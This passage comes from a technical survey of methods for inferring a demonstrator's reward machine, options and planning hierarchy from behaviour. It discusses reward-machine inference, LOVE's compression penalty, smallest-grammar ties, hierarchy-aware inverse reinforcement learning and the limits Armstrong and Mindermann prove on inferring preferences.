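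The robot behaves the same way after success and failure. Every action brings a reward of 1 after success and 0 after failure. No action is better than another in either case, so the bonus for randomness makes the robot choose uniformly among them. The observer therefore has no pair of histories that would require success and failure to be separate nodes.

A machine with three nodes can merge success and failure into a single node, "task over", without changing the robot's behaviour. At the discount factor of 0.9 used in the experiments, an endless reward of 1 per step has a value of 10 when it starts. The smaller machine can therefore give a single reward of 10 when the robot builds *b*, still give 0.2 for *d*, and give nothing afterwards, which leaves the robot's incentives to build *b* and avoid *d* unchanged.

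The minimal machine is therefore not the true one. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only a policy-equivalent machine, but no amount of data from this environment would recover the fourth node. The difference could matter in another environment, such as one where the robot has a switch that turns off all further rewards. After success, the robot would avoid the switch under the true machine but would have no reason to under the minimal one.

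Allowing the solver a fourth node doesn't help, because an observer can't tell how to use it. Suppose the possible events are *a*, *b*, *d* and "any other arrangement". We can split "task over" into two nodes, then choose which one the robot enters when it builds *b* or passes through *d*, and whether later events move it from one to the other. Even with the rule about repeated events, these choices give 108 machines that differ by more than their labels, or 648 if we count every numbering of the nodes. In some, a robot that has passed through *d* can later move to the node for success. Further solutions split one of the earlier stages instead.

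The two endings would be easy to distinguish if the observer could ask which is better. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how to recover a minimal machine from a teacher who compares sequences of events and corrects the learner's proposed machine when it is wrong.

### When the events are unknown too

In these examples the observer knows which cells belong to which room, and so knows in advance which distinctions between places might matter to the robot. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) remove this advantage, so the observer sees only the cells and actions and has to infer the label of each cell along with the machine. If we fix the label of one cell, there are about a billion ways to assign one of four labels to each of the other 15.

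The solver can handle this by adding variables for the labels, and the cutting argument gives the same sufficient length as before. Given the robot's behaviour after every nine-step history, the method grouped the patrol's cells into the correct rooms and found the correct machine. It returned 36 solutions because there are six ways to number the nodes and six ways to name the labels.

With six-step histories, 1,152 solutions remained. If each distinct machine appears under all 36 relabellings, these represent 1,152 / 36 = 32 distinct machines. When the observer knew the rooms, histories of the same length had left only one.

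An observer needs at least five yes-or-no answers to be sure of finding the right machine among 32, since each question can at best halve the candidates. Shehab and colleagues look for questions that come close to halving them. They sample the candidates and search for pairs of slightly longer histories that end in the same cell. For the best pairs, half of the sampled candidates send both histories to the same node and the other half send them to different nodes. They then look up how the robot behaves after each history. If its behaviour differs, they can eliminate every candidate that sends both histories to the same node.

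A pair of histories with the same behaviour can't eliminate anything, because different nodes may have the same policy. Comparing a pair is therefore less informative than asking an ideal yes-or-no question. The researchers allowed 250 pairs each time they extended the histories by a step, or up to 1,750 pairs as the length grew from six to 13.

They compared this method with choosing pairs at random, on the patrol task and a warehouse task. In the warehouse, the robot had to go back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. Histories of three steps left more than 150,000 candidates, and all histories of nine steps left only the 12 relabellings of the true machine.

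| Task | Candidates at the start | How the pairs were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | More than 150,000 | Using 100 sampled candidates | All 15 trials found the true machine by length 12 |
| Warehouse | More than 150,000 | Using 50 sampled candidates | Settled on the true machine by length 18 |
| Warehouse | More than 150,000 | At random | No useful constraints by length 20 |
| Patrol | 1,152 | Using 200 sampled candidates | 29 of 30 trials found the true machine by length 13 |
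| Patrol | 1,152 | Using 100 sampled candidates | 25 of 30 trials found the true machine by length 13 |
| Patrol | 1,152 | At random | An average of 378 candidates left at length 13 |

Choosing pairs also saved memory. For the patrol, using all histories up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes. The chosen pairs came from longer histories, but there were only 292,000 of them, and they took up 0.15 gigabytes. The total running time fell by about half.

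### What these results assume

Both papers guarantee recovery only if the demonstrator's policy maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the observer knows that policy after every history up to the required length. The randomness matters because it gives every action some probability, so the robot eventually returns to room A at every stage of its patrol. A more efficient demonstrator would provide much less information. When Ana walks straight across the tiles, she never stands on the same tile twice, so the method would have no two histories to compare and would return a one-node machine whatever her subgoals were.

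A learner working from real recordings would also have to estimate the probabilities of the actions after each history. The patrol has about 382,000 histories of cells up to nine steps long. Seeing each one 100 times would take tens of millions of recordings, even if they all occurred equally often. Using only selected histories would reduce the number of recordings, but someone would then have to get the demonstrator to follow those histories.

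In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), the published version of their first paper, Shehab and colleagues extend the method to finite sets of demonstrations. They use confidence bounds to judge whether a difference in behaviour is real, and a version of the solver that can discard constraints that seem mistaken. They also tried the method on 200 recordings, each 22 steps long, of thirsty mice in a maze. With two nodes allowed, it found a machine in which the mice first go to the water and then explore or return home, which fits what other researchers have reported about the mice. But the limit of two nodes ruled out a third stage, and nobody knows what reward machine, if any, describes a mouse's aims.

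Separating the nodes requires only that the demonstrator's behaviour depend on the current state and the node, so the demonstrator need not be optimal. The nodes therefore represent whatever the demonstrator remembers, which need not be progress through a task. Shehab and colleagues point out that an agent may also need memory because it can't observe everything. If Ana opens a cupboard and finds no tea, she will behave differently when she later stands in the same place. The method would give her a new node, although she has learned something about the kitchen rather than completed a stage of the task.

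The worlds in these experiments are also small and discrete, with at most 60 states in the examples above. The published version adds a robotic arm that moves through a continuous space, but the researchers describe finite data and richer environments as open problems when the labels are unknown.

### Machines that call other machines

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) extends the flat machines described so far by allowing one machine to call another, as a larger option calls a smaller one. In a simulated world based on Minecraft, an agent makes a book by making paper and leather in either order and then going to one more place. The machine for the book calls a machine for paper and a machine for leather, each of which requires two events in order. A call stack records where to resume when a called machine finishes. No machine may call itself, directly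 or through others.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that for every such hierarchy there is a flat machine that behaves identically. For a small task, the flat machine can be smaller. The three machines for the book have 11 nodes in total, while a flat machine needs nine. But the flat machine can also be exponentially larger. Suppose the lowest machine waits for event A and then event B, and each machine above it calls the one below twice. Ten such machines have three nodes each, or 30 in total, and describe a task of 1,024 events. A flat machine needs 1,025 nodes for the same task.

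Because a hierarchy and its flat equivalent give the same rewards for every sequence of events, they are also policy-equivalent. As with nested options, an observer can't tell from behaviour whether the demonstrator's task has levels. Counting nodes doesn't recover the levels either. Five machines with five nodes each, 25 in total, could describe the same 1,024 events if the lowest required the sequence A, B, A, B and each of the others called the one below four times. An observer who preferred the fewest nodes would choose this hierarchy over the one with ten levels, even if the demonstrator had used all ten.

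Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that their algorithm could learn some hierarchies whose flat equivalents were too large to learn efficiently from scratch. The algorithm had better information than an observer of behaviour would, because it explored the world itself and could see when it had reached the goal or failed. It was also given a set of tasks that build on one another, such as making paper, leather and a book, and it learned the simpler ones first. The researchers had therefore already chosen the subtasks from which it built its hierarchy.

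## What do option-learning algorithms return, and does preferring simplicity help?

Most algorithms that learn options from raw recordings have no events like those of a reward machine to mark the boundaries between options, so they have to find the boundaries and the options together. They usually search for the explanation with the highest likelihood. If several explanations tie, the algorithm still returns one of them, and which one may depend on random starting values or on a preference that its designers built in, often one for simple explanations.

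### Fitting by likelihood alone

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Learning Options via Compression* that maximum likelihood is an "underspecified" objective for learning options, because many solutions maximize it. Their examples are the two extremes described earlier, one option for each whole recording and one for each single step, neither of which helps much with a new task.

They first looked for the problem in simple sequences of plain coloured frames with no actions. In the "Simple Colors" data, each sequence consists of six randomly chosen blocks, and each block is three frames of yellow, blue or green. The "Conditional Colors" data are similar, except that a yellow block turns purple if it follows a blue or yellow one. In both, a successful method should put a boundary after every third frame.

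Jiang and colleagues compared their method, LOVE, with a baseline called VTA (variational temporal abstraction), an earlier method that divides a sequence by maximising a lower bound on the log-likelihood. LOVE adds a penalty for long descriptions. They ran each method from five random seeds. In the table, a lower loss means a better fit, and F1 combines precision (the share of inferred boundaries that are correct) with recall (the share of correct boundaries that the method finds).

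| Data | Measure | Likelihood only (VTA) | With penalty (LOVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Colors | Loss | 2868 ± 43 | 2838 ± 19 |
| Simple Colors | Boundary F1 | 0.82 ± 0.13 | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| Simple Colors | Description length | 7.58 ± 1.3 | 6.34 ± 0.75 |
| Conditional Colors | Loss | 2832 ± 7.7 | 2827 ± 1.9 |
| Conditional Colors | Boundary F1 | 0.83 ± 0.19 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Conditional Colors | Description length | 9.17 ± 1.76 | 6.83 ± 0.51 |

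On Conditional Colors, VTA's loss varied by about 0.3% between seeds, while its F1 score varied by 0.19 around an average of 0.83. Since F1 can't exceed 1, some runs must have scored well below the average. Some of VTA's segments spanned several blocks and others covered only part of one.

However, the runs were not exactly tied. The loss is a logarithm, so a difference of 5 would be a factor of about 150 in likelihood if the bound were exact. The experiment therefore shows that runs with nearly equal values of the training objective can produce quite different boundaries, but not that the explanations were observationally equivalent.

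### A penalty for long descriptions

To see how the penalty works, imagine sending a recording to someone who already has the options. We only need to name an option at each boundary, because the receiver can run it until it stops. Frequent options can have shorter names. With the best possible code, the average length of the message is

$$L = n\,H,\qquad H=-\sum_{o}p(o)\log p(o)$$

where $n$ is the average number of options per recording, counting repeats, and $p(o)$ is the share of those choices that go to option $o$. The entropy $H$ is low when a few options account for most choices. Jiang and colleagues minimise $L$ while requiring the loss to stay below a fixed limit.

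For Simple Colors, the three blocks have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so their entropy is about 1.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Six blocks take about 6.3 nats to encode. If every frame had its own option, the 18 choices would take about 19 nats, so the penalty strongly discourages one-step options.

Even so, training often got stuck on them. For their experiments with actions, Jiang and colleagues therefore also required every option to last at least three steps during training. They removed this rule when using the options on new tasks.

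These experiments used a 10-by-10 grid with random walls and six objects. A search program produced 2,000 demonstrations in which an agent collected three objects in a specified order. The demonstrations didn't include the instructions, so the method had to infer where the agent finished with one object and started toward the next. DDO in the table is Fox and colleagues' Discovery of Deep Options, trained with VTA's procedure instead of its original one.

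| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| DDO, options of at least three steps | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| VTA, options of at least three steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Without the minimum length, both likelihood-only methods learned options that lasted a single step. They found nearly all the correct boundaries because they put a boundary at every step, but only about one in five of their boundaries was correct. The minimum length prevented single-step options but didn't produce the right boundaries, so LOVE's advantage must come mainly from the penalty. All the methods reproduced the demonstrations well. For each method, the table reports the run that scored best on that method's own objective, out of three, so it doesn't show how much the boundaries varied between seeds.

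New agents then received the options as extra actions. When the agents had to collect three objects, DDO with the minimum length helped about as much as LOVE. Its options stopped in seemingly random places but still moved the agent towards objects. When the agents had to collect five objects and received a reward for each, those with DDO's options needed more than eight times as many steps as those with LOVE's. When they received a reward only after collecting all five, LOVE was the only method that succeeded. LOVE also did best in a three-dimensional version with camera images, where the demonstrations involved two objects and the new task involved four.

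### What the penalty leaves out

The penalty measures the message but not the options that the receiver needs to read it, so it doesn't rule out memorising whole recordings. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this omission and leave measuring the options for future work.

Suppose each possible Simple Colors sequence has its own option. There are 729 sequences, and naming one takes 6.3 nats on average, exactly as many as naming its six blocks. In the grid world, memorising whole lists can take fewer nats than naming their objects. If the ten kinds of object are equally common and all three objects on a list are different, naming the three separately takes $3\ln 10\approx 6.9$ nats. But there are only 720 possible lists, so naming an option for a whole list would take $\ln 720\approx 6.6$ nats. Such an option could head for the first object on its list that is still on the grid. This solution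 doesn't arise in practice because the designers limit the number of options, and perhaps also because a neural network would struggle to learn so many.

The result also depends on what the recordings leave out. If they had shown which object the agent had to collect next, one option, "fetch the object named", could have explained them all. The message would then have length zero, because there would be only one option to choose. By the same measure, the simplest account of Ana's walk across the tiles is a single option with no boundaries after the start.

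Like the limit on switches described earlier, the penalty can be used to choose between observationally equivalent explanations. The even explanation of Ana's stirring has 0.4 boundaries per turn and an entropy of 0.693, which gives a penalty of 0.277 nats per turn. The uneven one has 0.533 boundaries per turn and an entropy of 0.562, which gives a penalty of 0.300, so the even one is preferred.

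Finally, someone has to choose the penalty's weight. With five different fixed weights, LOVE's average F1 on Conditional Colors ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 for VTA. The average rose to 0.99 when an automatic procedure adjusted the weight under a limit that allowed a slightly worse fit than without compression, for example 5% worse. In rare cases, LOVE reproduced the frames imperfectly and so achieved a shorter description than the true blocks allow.

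### What later work found

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes adding a compression term to maximum likelihood as common. *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression* (2025) builds on LOVE, which it calls effective. But *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines option discovery as maximising the log-likelihood of a demonstration.

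*NBDI* (2025) reported a less favourable result. It tested LOVE on new tasks in surroundings that differed significantly from those in the recordings, whereas Jiang and colleagues had changed only the reward. In a maze, LOVE did about as well as SPiRL, an established method, but worse than NBDI's own method. In a simulated kitchen with more complex actions, its performance declined significantly. LOVE was originally designed for discrete actions, so the researchers had to add a network layer to handle continuous ones, which may account for part of the decline. The test measured how useful the options were and did not check whether their boundaries were correct.

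*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) also counts the space needed to store the dictionary of skills, which LOVE's objective leaves out. Adding a long phrase to the dictionary is then worthwhile only if it shortens the rest of the description enough to make up for the space it takes, which discourages a separate entry for every recording. However, the method also trains the agent to behave in ways that the dictionary can describe briefly. This makes sense for an agent in training, but an observer of Ana has to explain what she did and can't make her behaviour more regular.

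Other recent systems tolerate unnecessary options. *OneDemo* prompts a language model for an initial list of options, and the model may separate reaching from grasping when a single option would be enough. A later learning stage can shorten an unnecessary option until it takes almost no time. The robot works with or without the extra option, so the number of options on the list is weak evidence about the demonstration.

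Compression can also produce several levels at once. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) mentions a method that shortens sequences of robot actions by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges symbols that often occur side by side. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses a related algorithm, Sequitur. Its method, HiSD, first divides each video into short skills and writes it as a string of symbols. When a pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, Sequitur replaces both occurrences with a new symbol, and it removes any new symbol used only once. New symbols can contain earlier ones, so the result is a tree for each video.

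The tests of HiSD used 500 recordings of each task in Minecraft and in Craftax, a simpler two-dimensional game. The table shows how many different trees each method produced. OMPN, an earlier method, had extra information, including the actions, the correct order of the subtasks and the depth of the hierarchy.

| Task | Reference | HiSD | OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax: collect wood and stone in any order | 9 | 9 | 499 |
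| Craftax: make a stone pickaxe, fixed order | 1 | 36 | 500 |
| Craftax: make a stone pickaxe, varying order | 7 | 47 | 500 |
| Minecraft: collect stone, 14 kinds of skill | 151 | 500 | 500 |

In the second task, the demonstrator used the same skills in the same order every time, so one tree should have been enough. Harvey and colleagues attribute the extra trees to small errors in the first stage. Sequitur does not allow for noise, so it treats two nearly identical strings as different and may build different trees for them. The table uses each method's best run. Over five runs of the second task, the overlap between HiSD's skills and the reference labels averaged 66%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±15 percentage points. For CompILE, another earlier method, it averaged 45% ± 18. These scores are reported without likelihoods, so some runs may have fitted the data worse.

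Harvey and colleagues made the reference trees by running Sequitur on labels derived from game events, such as a change in the player's inventory, so the trees do not record the demonstrator's plans either. A perfect match would show that HiSD had found the right labels, but not that the demonstrator used the tree.

HiSD's hierarchies were nonetheless useful. In Craftax, an agent using one of them learned to make a wooden pickaxe within about 30,000 steps and did better than an agent that had only the separate skills. In Minecraft, an agent with the learned hierarchy collected a log half the time, while an agent with the reference hierarchy did so every time.

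### How many options are there?

Many methods need the number of options in advance. An observer can't choose it by maximising likelihood on the demonstrations, because adding options never makes the best possible fit worse. *DDCO*, a 2017 paper by Krishnan, Fox and colleagues that extends Discovery of Deep Options to continuous robot movements, uses cross-validation instead. It divides the demonstrations into ten parts, learns options from nine, and measures the likelihood of the tenth. After repeating this for each part, it chooses the number of options with the highest average likelihood on the parts left out.

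They tested this on a simulated three-link arm that pushed a box to targets on its left or right. The number of options that best predicted the left-out demonstrations also earned the most reward. But that number depended on what each option could do. The researchers used five options when each was a linear policy, but two were enough when each was a small neural network. With camera images as input, they used four options for one type of network and two for another. A single neural network could also earn the maximum reward after 60 demonstrations, although the two-option version needed only 30. Cross-validation finds a number of options that predicts well for a given type of policy and amount of data. The demonstrator was always a motion planner, and its number of skills didn't change when the researchers changed the network.

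Cross-validation also can't distinguish between observationally equivalent explanations, such as those with and without a copied option, because they give the left-out recordings the same probability too.

*Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues, 2022) allows infinitely many options in principle. Its prior gives the first option a random share of the total probability, the second a random share of what remains, and so on. With a typical setting, the first three options get one half, one quarter and one eighth on average, so later options are usually rare.

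A computer can't train infinitely many networks, so the method starts with a few options and regularly checks whether to add another. It adds one unless it already has an option that it uses less than a threshold the researchers choose.

In one test, an agent saw a message at the start and had to repeat it four steps later, after it had disappeared. The agent needs at least one option for each possible message, because otherwise nothing would carry the message forward. The method should find this number plus one spare. Across ten seeds for each number of messages, it found enough options and never overestimated by more than one. Here the researchers knew how many options the task needed because they had designed it.

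Villecroze and colleagues also noticed that training sometimes got stuck with too few options, so they added a bonus for using all the options equally, which rewards high entropy. LOVE penalizes high entropy. Splitting "stir anticlockwise" into two equally common copies raises the entropy of Ana's choices under the even explanation from 0.69 to 1.04. The likelihood stays the same, but Villecroze and colleagues' bonus increases and LOVE's penalty rises from 0.277 to 0.416 nats per turn. The two rules can therefore favour different sets of options on the same evidence.

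### When the simplest explanations tie

Even with a perfect measure of simplicity and a computer fast enough to find the shortest description, more than one description may tie for shortest. Ana is now serving tea to guests, and we write *a* when she takes a cup, *b* when she fills it and *c* when she carries it to the table. She serves three cups and takes a fourth before the recording ends, which gives the string *abcabcabca*.

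We can describe it with a small grammar in which a new symbol R stands for a repeated routine. A grammar's size is the number of symbols on the right-hand sides of its rules.

| | Grammar 1 | Grammar 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the string | (abc)(abc)(abc)a | a(bca)(bca)(bca) |
| Whole recording | R R R a | a R R R |
| Routine R | a b c | b c a |
| Size | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Boundaries after steps | 3, 6, 9 | 1, 4, 7 |

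No smaller grammar exists, because six symbols can produce a string of at most nine letters (three copies of a three-letter routine). In the first grammar, Ana's routine is to take a cup, fill it and carry it to the table. In the second, it is to fill a cup, carry it to the table and come back for the next one. The two share no boundaries. LOVE's penalty is also the same for both, 2.25 nats, because each description is a sequence of four options in which one option appears three times.

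A slightly different recording would break the tie, but not necessarily in favour of the routine Ana actually follows, because which grammar is smaller depends on when the recording starts and stops. If the camera had stopped one step earlier, the string would have been *abcabcabc*, and the first routine would have given the smaller grammar. If it had instead started one step later, the string would have been *bcabcabca*, and the second routine would have given the smaller grammar.

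Ties like this can be common. Carrascosa and colleagues prove in *The Smallest Grammar Problem as Constituents Choice and Minimal Grammar Parsing* (2011) that the number of smallest grammars for a string can grow exponentially with its length. Two smallest grammars may share no part except the whole string.

The number of equally short descriptions can grow exponentially even if we already know which routines the grammar may use. Suppose a string consists of copies of *aba*, and the permitted routines are *ab* and *ba*. We can divide each copy as (ab)a or a(ba), and both take two symbols, so ten copies have 1,024 such descriptions. Carrascosa and colleagues conclude that it may be "naive" to expect a single correct hierarchy from this approach.

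They also examined real sequences, including two English texts and a piece of DNA. For each, they used a search algorithm to choose a set of repeated parts, then counted the smallest grammars that used those parts. There were far too many grammars to list, but in one of the texts, all of them treated 89% of the positions the same way at the top level. About 10% of positions had two possible treatments and 1% had three. Longer parts varied less than shorter ones. The huge number of grammars therefore came mostly from many independent choices about small details.

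This is better news for an observer than the theorem suggests, because a very large number of tied grammars can still share an outline. However, the 89% figure measures agreement only between grammars with the same set of parts. We can't infer from it how much grammars with different parts would agree, and Ana's two routines are different parts.

In practice, an observer may not find a smallest grammar, because the problem is NP-hard and no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *Exact Algorithms and Complexity of the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) shows that trying every way to divide the string into consecutive blocks solves the problem. There are as many divisions as one-level segmentations, so this is easy for Ana's ten steps, but 100 steps have more than $10^{29}$. Faster methods such as Sequitur return a small grammar that may not be the smallest. Carrascosa and colleagues warn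 that a difference in size too slight to matter for data compression can completely change the structure.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in, and even a small change in how we count can decide whether a hierarchy is worth having. Carrascosa and colleagues normally add one to the size for each rule, to mark where the rule ends. The table shows how counting with or without this extra one changes the comparison between two descriptions of Ana repeatedly filling a cup and carrying it, one with a routine for the two actions and one without.

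| Recording | Counting symbols only | Adding one per rule |
|---|---|---|
| *abab* | Flat 4, routine 4 | Flat 5, routine 6 |
| *ababab* | Flat 6, routine 5 | Flat 7, routine 7 |
| *abababab* | Flat 8, routine 6 | Flat 9, routine 8 |

After three repetitions, the first way of counting favours a routine and the second gives a tie. Ana's behaviour doesn't determine which way of counting is right.

The choice of basic actions matters just as much. If an observer's language already has a single word for "fill, carry and take the next cup", the second grammar for *abcabcabca* needs only four symbols and no extra rule. If it instead has a word for "take, fill and carry", the first grammar is shorter by the same margin. For general-purpose programming languages, a standard theorem shows that switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, because we can always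 include a translator. For a very long recording, this constant is small relative to the total length. But however long the recording is, the constant can easily exceed the difference in description length between two hierarchies for making tea.

Research on sentence structure shows that this is a practical problem. Siyari and Gallé (2016), in *The Generalized Smallest Grammar Problem*, report that nobody had successfully used smallest grammars to infer the grammar behind a text. They allowed a symbol to have more than one expansion, though it still could not contain itself. This gave smaller descriptions on standard test data, and the rules matched the syntax of natural language much better. The texts were the same, so the improvement came from a better choice of description language.

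We could also prefer descriptions that are easy to use over short ones. *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (2026) shows that grammars close to the minimum size can differ greatly in how much work it takes to expand them into the full string. A person with plenty of memory but little time might organise a task differently from someone with plenty of time but little memory. To use simplicity as a guide to either person's plan, an observer would first have to know whether that person is trying to save memory or time.

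### Predicting well without matching the plan

LOVE could reasonably be defended on the grounds that compression is for prediction, and that a good description needn't match what went on in the demonstrator's head. LOVE was meant to find options that would help agents learn new tasks, and in experiments it did. Ana's two routines likewise both predict that she will fill the cup she is holding, whether she has just started a round or just finished one.

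But accepting this defence means giving up the claim that simplicity reveals the demonstrator's hierarchy. For example, the smallest reward machine for the block-stacking robot predicted the robot's behaviour perfectly but had one node fewer than the true machine. A theorem about irrational agents raises a similar problem for observers who try to infer both a person's goals and how that person plans.

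Simplicity would be evidence about the plan if demonstrators tended to use compact plans. People who reuse a few familiar routines might do so, and a prior that favours short descriptions would then be right more often than not. Showing that demonstrators in general have this tendency would require evidence from cases where the plan is known. Even then, the prior wouldn't help with an exact tie such as Ana's, where both plans are equally compact.

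The grid world is one case where we know how the demonstrations were produced. LOVE's boundaries largely matched the lists of objects, so compression recovered the order of the subgoals that the researchers had specified. But the demonstrator was breadth-first search, which calculates a route to each object without using any stored skills. LOVE's description therefore included a reusable skill, walking to an object and picking it up, that the program producing the demonstrations did not have.

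## Can the demonstrator's reward and planning hierarchy be inferred together?

The search program that produced the grid-world demonstrations always took a shortest route. People often take longer ones, and an observer may not know what they want or how they plan. A detour like Ana's across the kitchen tiles, which earlier counted as evidence of a subgoal, could then have other causes. She may enjoy the longer route, or she may be following a familiar routine that isn't the best way to get where she is going.

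Suppose Ana walks to the bakery every morning. She can take a lane, which takes two minutes, or go over the bridge and past the station, which takes three: one to the bridge, one to the station and one to the bakery. If each minute lowers her reward by 1 and she chooses a route with probability proportional to $\exp(-\text{minutes})$, she would take the longer route on 27% of mornings. But she takes it on 42%. The table gives three explanations.

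| Explanation | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | To arrive soon, but on 21% of mornings she has an errand at the station | Street by street |
| Liking | To arrive soon, but the walk over the bridge is worth 0.69 minutes to her | Street by street |
| Routine | Only to arrive soon | Street by street, or with a practised routine, "walk to the station" |

All three explanations predict that she takes the longer way on 42% of mornings, so no number of recorded mornings can distinguish them. But they differ in how a navigation app that always sends her down the lane would affect her. If she was following a routine, the app saves her time. If she likes the bridge, it takes away a walk she prefers, and if she has errands, it makes her miss them.

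### Noisy choices among options

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for demonstrators who rely on routines. They imagine someone who crosses a city by taxi because taxis have worked well before, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. An observer who assumes this person plans well could conclude that they like sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan treat the hierarchy as a shortcut that people use to make planning easier, whereas Nakahashi and colleagues had treated it as part of the task. The best route a person can build from their routines may therefore not be the best route available.

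Their demonstrator has a set of options, which includes every single action. In state $s$, the probability of choosing option $o$ is

$$P(o\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,o))}{\sum_{o'}\exp(\beta Q(s,o'))}$$

where $Q(s,o)$ is the long-run reward to expect after starting $o$ in $s$, given that the later choices will be just as noisy. A larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. In the options model described earlier, the high-level policy could be anything. Here the reward determines it, once we know the options and $\beta$, and this is what lets an observer infer the reward from the choices.

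The observer still sees only states and actions, so the likelihood is again a sum over hidden histories. Under the routine explanation of Ana's walk, with $\beta=1$, she starts at home and chooses the lane with probability 58%, or a single step to the bridge or the routine with probability 21% each. If she steps to the bridge, she is equally likely to take another single step to the station or start the routine there. The longer walk can therefore come from starting the routine at home (21.2%), taking two single steps (10.6%), or taking a single step and then starting the routine (10.6%), for a total probability of 42.4%.

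The number of histories grows quickly on longer trips. Cundy and Filan consider $m$ landmarks, each reachable by an option from $n$ other states, and count $n^m$ possible option sequences. With five landmarks, each reachable from ten states, there are 100,000 sequences. If any state can be the destination of an option, the number grows exponentially with the number of states.

Their procedure lists every sequence of options. An observer who needs only the total probability can instead compute it step by step, as with hidden Markov models, because the chance of choosing an option depends only on the state where the demonstrator chooses it. The harder problem is that the observer usually doesn't know which options the demonstrator has.

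### The taxi driver

Cundy and Filan tested the method on a simulated taxi driver in a 5-by-5 grid. The driver picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers them to another. The driver normally loses 1 point for each move, loses 10 for a failed attempt to pick up or put down the passenger, and gains 20 for a delivery. The observer knows all this, but not which cells, up to five of them, the driver can enter without losing a point. These might be quiet streets or streets the driver enjoys. The driver's options lead to cells beside the landmarks rather than to the landmarks themselves, as if the driver knew the way to work and found a nearby landmark from there.

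In one experiment, Cundy and Filan gave the method the driver's options, and it kept assigning high probability to the true reward as it received more trips. A standard method that ignored the hierarchy, and so assumed the wrong planner, assigned the true reward a lower and lower probability as trips were added.

In another experiment, the method also had to infer the options. After five trips, it gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard method. The paper reports about 6.7 million candidate rewards, but that figure seems to count each set of free cells once for every order in which the cells can be listed. Ignoring order, there are 68,406 sets of up to five cells, so 0.55 is still a strong result.

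Much of that strength came from the prior. It allowed at most three options, each following a shortest route to one of 16 cells near the landmarks, which left only 697 possible sets. The driver's actual set was among them. The 0.55 figure also applies when the method uses the correct value of $\beta$.

Without such a prior, the number of options is enormous. A deterministic policy picks one of $|A|$ actions in each of $|S|$ states, so there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, not $|S|^{|A|}$ as Cundy and Filan write. The taxi problem has 500 states and six actions, which gives about $10^{389}$ policies, compared with about $10^{16}$ under the published formula. Each policy could also have many different rules for starting and stopping. The experiment therefore shows that five trips can identify a reward when an observer already knows roughly what the driver's routines look like.

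### Players looking for an encyclopedia page

The other test used games played by people on Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking as few links as possible. Cundy and Filan modelled a player who loses 1 for each click and gains 20 at the target page. They gave this player options for reaching the pages that occurred most often in the training games, such as "United States" and "Europe". The model fitted best with about 150 of these options, and including them halved the negative log-likelihood of the training games.

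The method then predicted, from the beginning of each new game, which of two pages was the target. The wrong page was a random one as far from the player's current page as the target was, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy averaged 62% without the options and 66% with them. This was about as good as an earlier method based on text similarity between articles, but below the best earlier results.

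So the options improved predictions of what real players wanted, but this is weaker evidence about how the players planned. The researchers chose the destinations by popularity and gave every player the same ones, instead of inferring each person's routines. They also didn't compare the model with one in which players plan click by click but get a small bonus for visiting familiar pages. As with Ana's bridge, a liking for certain pages and a routine for reaching them can produce similar paths.

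### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of data can solve the problem without assumptions about the planner. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ are compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. In their setup, the observer already knows the whole policy, so more demonstrations would add no information.

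If the planner must be inferred along with the reward, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy $\pi$ there is a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Given this ambiguity, Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does to help, there is a possible reward under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

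A planner that ignores its input seems contrived, so we might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs from the policy alone:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns $\pi$ | Zero everywhere | She follows a script and wants nothing |
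| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others | She wants to perform each action for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others | She dislikes each action and always does what she dislikes most |

Degenerate planner-reward pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair compatible with the demonstrator's policy. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives the policy, and this takes only a short extra program, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the policy, because a few lines of code can build the pair from the policy. This holds in any programming language that can express these operations briefly.

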